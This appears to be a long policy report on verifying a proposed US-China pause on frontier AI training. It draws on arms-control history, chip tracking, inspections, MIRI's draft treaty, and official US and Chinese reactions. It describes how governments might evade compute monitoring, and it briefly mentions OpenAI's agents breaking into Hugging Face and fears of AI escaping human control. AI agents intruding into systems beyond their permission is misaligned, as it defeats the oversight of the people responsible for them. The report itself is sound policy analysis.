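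This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) points out that nuclear agreements also have to restrict companies, protect sensitive information and keep track of materials with civilian uses. International inspectors regularly visit nuclear power plants, for example, including some owned by private companies. Baker thought governments would probably accept a smaller burden of inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI's dangers a lower priority, but that this might change as those dangers became more pressing.

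Superintelligence also differs from the SS-20 because nobody has built it. In 1987 each government knew what it was giving up and what it would get in return. Trump and Xi would have to ban a system whose abilities, value and warning signs their own experts dispute. Neither would have to destroy anything, though, and no army or company yet depends on the system. Governments have banned a weapon before any army used it widely. A 1995 agreement prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. But those lasers offered only a modest military advantage, so governments gave up little by banning them.

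The INF Treaty covered two countries, and the American negotiators insisted on leaving out British and French missiles. An AI agreement could also start with two countries, but it could not stay that way for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that developers elsewhere would probably reach the American and Chinese frontier in a couple of years. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

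Nuclear treaties are also a poor guide to ending a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that defined when its purpose was complete and the whole treaty should lapse. Most instead explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke recommends an initial pause of fixed length, during which a new international organization would work out the conditions for resuming development. He also recommends that a country wanting to withdraw in an emergency give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long.

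### The Biological Weapons Convention

Sanders wants to stop governments and companies from developing more advanced AI. The INF Treaty restricted development only as a supplement to destroying existing missiles, so the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is closer to his proposal. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. The convention has no inspection system. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

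The Soviet Union helped write the convention and violated it from the start. It hid much of its weapons program inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected that year, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

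*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, concludes that the lack of formal verification allowed such violations and undermined later efforts to strengthen the convention. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its biotechnology companies' secrets. American AI companies would have the same concern about inspections.

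An AI ban without inspections could fail in the same way. A data center may be serving customers or training a banned model, just as a laboratory that studies anthrax may be making a vaccine or a weapon. But training frontier AI requires a large data center, which is harder to hide than a secret laboratory that can fit inside an ordinary building.

American senators already suspected the Soviet violations when they debated the INF Treaty. Steve Symms, a Republican from Idaho, proposed delaying it until the president certified that Moscow was obeying the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The Senate set his proposal aside by 86 votes to 11, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The treaty provided for inspectors, and senators were willing to make it with a government they suspected of breaking an earlier agreement.

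### The nuclear test bans

Bans on nuclear tests have a better record, mainly because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. It shakes the ground, and an explosion in the air also spreads radioactive particles that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometers away. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their negotiators finished the treaty text in less than two weeks.

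The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their nuclear test ban because these were easier to confuse with earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviets would accept only three. Both governments accepted inspections in principle, but they failed to reach a complete ban because they couldn't agree on the details. Daley (2026) opens his warnings about AI agreements in *Proving the Negative* with this disagreement.

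The partial ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development. Both superpowers moved testing underground and carried out most of their tests after 1963. McGuire notes that by then they had also collected extensive data from earlier tests. A limit on compute could similarly leave room for further development. Finke points out that a cap on training would not stop AI from improving, because researchers would still find better training data and more efficient methods.

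A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Its international sensor network works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. AI training produces no comparable signal. Satellite images can be used to find a large data center and estimate its power use, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

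### Scholars who defend and reject the analogy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Other critics whom Hatz cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that governments have no shared experience of an AI disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima.

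*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the comparison. It concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly but relies mainly on nuclear arms control, because the possible harm is on a similar scale and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The paper is about military AI, so its argument applies less well to Sanders's pause, which would mostly affect commercial models.

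Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can draw on it for terms to describe rivalry between states and for examples of failed methods to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, which is mainly how Sanders uses it. The example of Reagan and Gorbachev is good evidence that hostile governments can accept limits their own officials thought impossible, but much weaker evidence that the same kind of treaty would work for AI.

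In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) writes that the AI talks and incident hotline agreed in September are confidence-building measures, the kind of voluntary steps that rivals used in the Cold War to avoid accidents and misunderstandings. The talks and hotline do not limit what either country can build, so they fall well short of arms control.

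In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda (2026) looks to past arms control for practical methods. Panda recommends starting the technical work on verification now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and setting up an exchange between experts. The test ban is a precedent for this too. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions, five years before their governments signed a test ban treaty.

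## How a pause could be verified

Sanders's appeal left out verification, which the United States and China would both need before agreeing to pause. A hypothetical example shows why, and how much evidence each country would need.

### Why each side needs evidence

Two rival governments each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government that is choosing.

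| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

If either government races, people also lose control of AI with probability p, in which case both governments get −10 instead of the value in the table.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 2, because nobody is racing. Racing is worth

4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 4 − 14p.

Pausing is therefore better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%.

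If the rival races, the danger exists whatever the government does. Racing is worth 1 − 11p and pausing is worth −10p, so racing is better by 1 − p. A government certain that its rival was racing would race too, even if it thought disaster was likely.

In practice a government would be unsure. If q is the probability that the rival really pauses, pausing is better when

q > (1 − p) ÷ (13p − 1).

Leaders who are more afraid of AI can accept weaker evidence. At a 15% risk of losing control, a government would need to be almost 90% confident in its rival. It would need to be only 50% confident at a 20% risk, and about 24% confident at a 30% risk.

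Verification also makes cheating less attractive. If the rival would detect secret racing early and resume its own work before it fell behind, the cheater could expect a payoff of about 1 instead of 4. That is worse than the 2 from a mutual pause, even if AI poses no danger.

The example assumes that both governments value the outcomes equally, agree on p and choose only once. It also assumes that a pause by both removes the danger and that one racer is as dangerous as two. If instead one racer created a 20% risk and two created a 30% risk, pausing alone would be worth −2 and joining the race −2.3, so a government would do slightly better to pause even if its rival didn't.

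A footnote in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

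### How many chips a training run needs

How easily a training run can be detected depends largely on how many chips it needs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 40% of its theoretical maximum. That is about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days.

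| Operations | Significance | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 290,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | 2,900 |
| 10²⁴ | Upper limit in the draft agreement described below | 290 |
| 10²² | Level at which that draft requires monitoring | 3 |

Newer chips are several times faster, so a developer using them would need fewer. A developer willing to wait could also cheat with a tenth as many chips by running them for 1,000 days.

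With cooling and other equipment, 290,000 H100s would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as 300,000 American homes. The 290 chips in the third row would draw 0.4 megawatts, less than a large hospital. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data center with more than 100,000 such chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Governments could therefore check compliance with a ban on the largest training runs far more easily than with a ban on medium-sized ones.

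### Tracking chips and finding hidden data centers

Chip tracking would start at the factory, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number, follow the chip through sale and delivery, and compare the totals with what data centers report. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods and points out that customs and bank records could reveal unexplained purchases.

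Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so it would have to admit inspectors to its factories. An agreement must specify which chips to track, and many proposals exclude ordinary computer processors and the graphics chips in gaming computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also excludes them and does not settle whether someone could use them to break an agreement.

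Once a chip is installed, its owner could prove roughly where it is by having it reply to messages from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds, or one millisecond each way, must be within 200 kilometers of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive. The method could show that a chip had not left the country, but not what the chip was computing. An owner might also get another device to reply in the chip's place.

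A government could use satellites and aircraft to look for data centers that its rival had not declared. Infrared cameras can detect heat from the chips, and electricity records might show a factory or warehouse drawing far more power than its stated business needs. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to defeat these methods, including building underground, releasing the heat into a lake or putting the data center inside a power station. Such measures would be expensive for a site with 290,000 chips but hardly necessary for one with 290.

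### Inspecting declared data centers

Under most proposals, each government would declare its large data centers and let inspectors visit to count the chips, check serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. The INF Treaty's missile inspections worked similarly, and the chemical weapons treaty lets members request an inspection at short notice if they suspect cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but points out that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Counting chips also reveals little about what they computed before the inspection.

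Monitoring equipment could fill that gap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three main options:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a protected record of the programs they run. This would give the clearest view, but each government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or altered.
- Devices attached to the network cables could record the data that chips exchange. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centers, while the most secure ones would need redesigned hardware.
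- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity. They would reveal less about the work itself, but would show whether the chips were busier than the owner claimed.

Such equipment must withstand skilled engineers with a motive to defeat it. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics chips that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues cite this as the closest precedent for chips that report forbidden work. But within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that disabled the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had found a way around it on the rest. A government would put far more effort into evading a limit on AI than the miners did.

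The 2026 *Fingerprinting* paper proposes taking a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both governments must trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file changes the code. The method would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was legal.

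### Checking a declared training run

A developer could also prove that it trained a model in the way it declared. Baker and colleagues discuss methods that would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer records its code and training data, and saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
2. It gives inspectors digital fingerprints of these records, so that it cannot change them later without being caught.
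3. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the training at random and repeat them on computers that both governments trust.
4. They compare each result with the next saved copy of the model.
5. They add up all the declared work and compare it with what the data center's chips could have done in that time.

The fourth step is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. A dishonest developer might also design code or data to look harmless in the parts that inspectors rerun.

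In the fifth step, small measurement errors can hide a lot of computing. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ useful operations. If inspectors could measure their use only to within 5%, the owner could hide up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a sixth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, so one data center of this size could not hide a banned training run within the error. But the hidden operations would be well over a limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues studied only the use of thousands of chips over several months, which fits the bill's threshold but not the lower limit.

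Inspectors could protect the company's secrets by repeating the training inside a sealed facility and taking no storage devices out. Both precautions would slow their work.

### Evidence from staff

Some violations would be easier to detect through whistleblowers than through technical monitoring. Governments could reward engineers who report secret projects, protect them from punishment and give them a safe way to contact inspectors. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays financial whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2018, three people who had exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

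An engineer who exposed a secret state program would run a much greater risk than a banker who reports an employer to a regulator, especially in China. Regular interviews with every key employee could help, because nobody would have to stand out by asking for a meeting. Inspectors could also compare the answers to find contradictions. But a government could choose loyal staff and rehearse their answers. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons program for more than 15 years, until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

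Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use but are unsure how well they would work. They count interviews and spying as separate checks and recommend using several kinds of checks together. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it is 87.5%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government that hid a data center from satellites would also choose its staff carefully.

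### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues combined many of these methods in the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It has 15 articles and would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its limits depend on how much compute a developer uses for training:

- Below 10²² operations, developers could train models freely.
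- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that already existed when the agreement began, further training above 10²³ operations would be illegal.

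These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the maximum compute, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start at ten times the maximum. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide safety margin because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. For the same reason, they based their limits on compute, whereas the bill defines superintelligence by its abilities.

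The draft also covers any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments would have to find all such groups and place them in declared, monitored facilities. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because even an efficient developer would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations with 16 H100s.

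Governments would also ban or supervise research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. A technical body would employ the inspectors and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, if other methods failed, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. These could target countries that had never joined.

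That last power could start the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent, particularly if the evidence was ambiguous. The joint permission rule would also let each government block the other's lawful research. A well-equipped university laboratory could reach 10²² operations in about a week, so inspectors might have many requests to consider. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, given the doubts expressed in the draft about finding small groups of chips.

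A more serious problem has developed since 2025. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. If new training stopped, people could still use the models they already had to design better methods in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can detect new training much more easily than they can check how people use existing models.

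### Why a fixed limit weakens

A compute limit is useful only as long as a given amount of compute produces roughly the same ability, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years and 1.4 × 10²⁴ in six. The number of chips needed would fall from 290,000, which are hard to hide, to about 11,000 and then to 400, which intelligence agencies might well miss.

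Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. An agreement that had worked for years could therefore become inadequate within months of a single discovery.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. But their largest models used only 10¹⁹ operations, and the gains may be different for frontier models.

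Recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that progress has sped up. On 22 November, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard formulas for the effect of extra compute would have predicted a slowdown.

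This does not mean that compute limits now weaken seven times as fast. A company can reduce its loss by using more compute as well as by finding better methods, and a limit would stop the first. The figures also come from only 13 models, all made by one company. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the loss fell faster because OpenAI, after struggling to scale up pretraining for two years, applied the research and spare compute it had accumulated in that time all at once. If that is right, the loss may soon fall more slowly again.

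Two broader measures of AI ability do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR put forward the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The November figures therefore justify reviewing a limit often, but they are a poor basis for calculating how quickly to lower it.

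### Limits on loss instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures because he wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. He hopes this could support shared safety standards and efforts to pace development (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, 2026). Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would not weaken as training became more efficient, because it applies to the result of training. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better guide than compute alone.

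However, loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of ability to GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but discusses this and other drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

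Loss would also be harder than compute for rivals to check. Inspectors would need access to the model and a set of test texts that the developer had never seen, since the developer could otherwise train the model to predict them. They could not measure the loss of a hidden model, though they might detect the electricity its chips use. Loss could therefore supplement a compute limit in declared data centers, but it would not help find undeclared ones.

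### Lower limits, research bans and shorter pauses

The simplest way to deal with better methods is to lower the compute limit regularly. If efficiency triples each year, the limit and the size of the chip groups that inspectors track must both fall to a third each year to have the same effect. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. By the fourth or fifth year, inspectors would have to monitor gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. Lowering the limits can keep an agreement working for a few years, but not for decades.

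MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research to stop the improvements themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to make them, so governments could interview many of them and watch for sudden career changes. Inspectors could also check that large training runs used only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds this useful because people running a secret project would want to use their discoveries in the large, monitored data centers. These inspections would not stop someone from making a discovery in a small secret data center and using it there.

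Research bans have further weaknesses. A new training method may consist of a few pages of mathematics, and an American law against publishing it would face a First Amendment challenge. Most of the gains that Patel and Han measured came from better data, but it is hard to write a rule that bans such improvements while allowing ordinary cleaning and sorting. Counting skilled people will also become less informative as AI agents do more of the research. A research ban would probably slow progress in universities and public companies, where people want to publish and keep their jobs, but it would do much less to slow a secret government program.

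A shorter pause would avoid some of these problems. If efficiency tripled each year, a compute limit set at a tenth of the level that worried negotiators would remain effective for about two years. After five years, efficiency would have increased 243-fold. A pause of one or two years could therefore rely mainly on a cautious compute limit, without such broad restrictions on research.

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but doubt it would be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence. Better methods developed during a short pause would also make AI's jump in ability larger when training resumed. Negotiators would have to choose between a short pause they could check fairly well and a long one that might give scientists enough time but would become steadily harder to enforce. They could start with a short pause and renew it only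 if verification had improved.

### What inspectors could check soon

Governments could start checking the largest data centers within months. Intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are, and inspectors need no new technology to count chips, examine sales records or interview staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. For example, an inspector in a data center can confirm that its chips are switched off.

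A less costly method would be to remove the fastest cables between chips. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but much less to answer customers' questions. With slower connections, a company could keep selling access to its existing models but would struggle to train a new one. Scher and colleagues base this on 2025 training methods. The method would probably work less well against reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do for customers.

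Checking exactly what working chips are doing, without on-site inspectors and without exposing company secrets, will take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. They think technicians could then add such features to existing chips in one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably get around both built-in and external monitoring until engineers make substantial progress. They recommend trial programs and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

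Existing methods can support a short pause on the largest training runs if both governments admit inspectors and accept some risk of small-scale cheating, but they can't enforce MIRI's much lower limits. The Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ falls between those limits and the largest runs. Inspectors could check compliance with it reasonably well in declared data centers, but a hidden group of 2,900 chips might escape notice.

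Some preparation does not depend on a treaty. Researchers from the United States, China and Europe jointly examined past cooperation and possible verification methods in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. MIRI suggests that the two governments begin by tracking chips at home and funding verification research, then tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would test inspection methods together before agreeing to binding limits on training.

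## How Washington, Beijing and the public responded before the summit

Trump and Xi met eleven days after the press first reported Sanders's appeal. Neither government publicly asked how anyone would verify a pause. Almost everything officials in Washington and Beijing said about slowing AI was a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had backed pacing AI development on 12 September. Most of the people who responded to Sanders were American politicians and activists, and several agreed with him.

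### Trump's posts of 14 September

On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Scribner reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) that this was the third day running Trump had rejected calls for safety rules.

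Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) describes Trump's posts as a reply to the company leaders. In one, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said "the only one that is happy about it is China." In another he warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" That afternoon he called the fear that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX," according to Axios.

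Trump also called Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a pause would leave idle. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Forlini reported. Vice President Vance told reporters that Americans should not be scared of anything. He had earlier said he did not know whether to pause, because China might not.

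Trump's weakest argument is that a clever president is protection enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while Trump was president, and no president could have stepped in during the days when OpenAI's own staff did not know what was happening. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, and his successor might not meet his standard.

Trump's administration has not relied on his judgment alone, either. He boasted in the same posts that it had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk and that one of its more advanced models had faced a temporary ban. The administration therefore accepts that a government may stop a model, but objects to fixed rules about when it should.

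The argument that a pause would hurt the economy is stronger. Building data centers has produced a large share of American economic growth in Trump's second term, and stocks slipped that Monday morning on the prospect of a slowdown. A full pause would presumably cost more than pacing, and Sanders did not address that cost in his short appeal.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some of Trump's allies had long suspected the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that Anthropic was serving its own interests by frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

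The charge fits part of what Amodei proposed in September 2026. Anthropic can easily afford to give a team of outside evaluators desks and laptops, while a company with 30 employees might struggle to. The charge fits the proposed speed limit less well, because the limit would bind frontier companies, including Anthropic, first. Experts and former government evaluators outside the administration had similar suspicions. They told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

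The charge of regulatory capture fails almost completely against Sanders, because he wants to stop the leading companies, put their executives at risk of prison and transfer half their stock to the public. But regulatory capture could become a problem for his bill later. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate.

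### Two answers from the Chinese foreign ministry

China's foreign ministry showed no sign of welcoming the American calls for a slowdown at its 14 September briefing, although Trump claimed China was happy about them. A Reuters reporter asked about Amodei, Altman and Musk, and mentioned Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI. His full answer is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*.

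Forlini treated this as a rejection of a slowdown, as did Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The transcript supports a narrower reading, because Guo did not say whether AI should slow down. The question combined a slowdown with a claim about the danger from China, and "fear-mongering" could refer to either. Sanders did not come up in the exchange.

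Bloomberg asked Guo to clarify the next day. He said AI's rapid development made it all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control," according to the ministry's transcript of 15 September. This was much closer to what the American company leaders had said, but Guo still took no position on slowing down. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported. Sanders's treaty between two countries does not fit that position easily, although China could present it as a first step towards a wider agreement.

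On 21 September Beijing confirmed Xi's visit. According to the ministry's transcript for that day, Guo said the two presidents would discuss "major issues concerning bilateral ties and world peace and development" and did not mention AI.

### China's official view of loss of control

On the day of Guo's first answer, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology could advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. Two days earlier, Amodei had given almost the same reason for slowing down.

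The committee did not reach his conclusion. The framework describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority and treats preventing risks as the way to make that innovation safe. It lists technical and administrative safeguards and includes an appendix on AI agents, but nothing in it requires Chinese officials to ask a company to stop training.

China's concern about losing control of AI also predates the September debate. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, traces it through three years of official documents. According to the first version of the framework, from September 2024, no one could rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI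 agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, and in July Xi said AI should "always remain under human control."

These documents make it harder to dismiss a treaty by arguing that Chinese leaders do not believe in the danger. Of the two presidents, Trump is the one who called the danger a hoax. But Chinese officials may believe that loss of control is possible and still expect ordinary regulation to prevent it.

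### Chen Yixin's different list of dangers

In an article that drew international attention on 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI a new strategic battleground among the major powers. He wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, closer coordination between departments, and faster work on AI laws. The article appeared in a magazine published by the country's internet regulator, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarizes it at length.

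Most of the dangers he described come from people who use AI against China. He wrote that hostile forces can use generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumors cheaply and on a huge scale, which poses "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security." Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese documents, explains that the ministry has in mind networks of artificial commenters that sound like different real people and could undermine the Communist Party's rule. Chen also worried about foreign spies using AI to gather secrets and Chinese users pasting sensitive information into foreign chatbots.

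According to the Straits Times article, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Such models can find software weaknesses that attackers could use against power grids or banks.

Chen called for more research on chips, software and the principles of AI so that China depends less on foreign technology, and a pause would interrupt some of that work. But his argument could also support a pause. If American hacking models threaten China, a treaty that stopped American companies from building better ones would make China safer. Even a Chinese security official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would then have a reason to want a pause, and Sanders could have used this point.

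### Chinese researchers and the Chinese public

Chinese experts disagree about how much to fear advanced AI. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, three prominent scientists who help lead China's AI safety institute, have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a treaty and so has an interest in finding such signals. But Paul Triolo, who follows China's technology policy for the consulting firm DGA, also told Forlini that Chinese safety researchers were very worried about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

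Xue is less pessimistic than his place on MIRI's list suggests. In an interview with Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, he complained that much of the discussion assumes humanity must passively accept whatever happens. He said China could guide AI's development much more actively, and that no other country was as proactive. Someone who believes this can take the danger seriously and still see little need for a pause.

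Others are more afraid of the American companies than of AI itself. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic getting advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, in a post that Forlini said was spreading widely. Liu wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. A ban on superintelligence might suit him better than Amodei's plan, which would let Anthropic keep its lead. But the Sanders–Casar bill's limits on open-weight models would not suit him.

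A few Chinese commentators have openly favored going slower. *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary published in February by the state-run newspaper China Daily, argued that slowing down to lay a foundation for safety was better than chasing quick success. It put the greater responsibility on countries with advanced AI, which in practice means the United States first but also China. Its publication in a state newspaper shows that the government permits this opinion, but the leadership may not share it.

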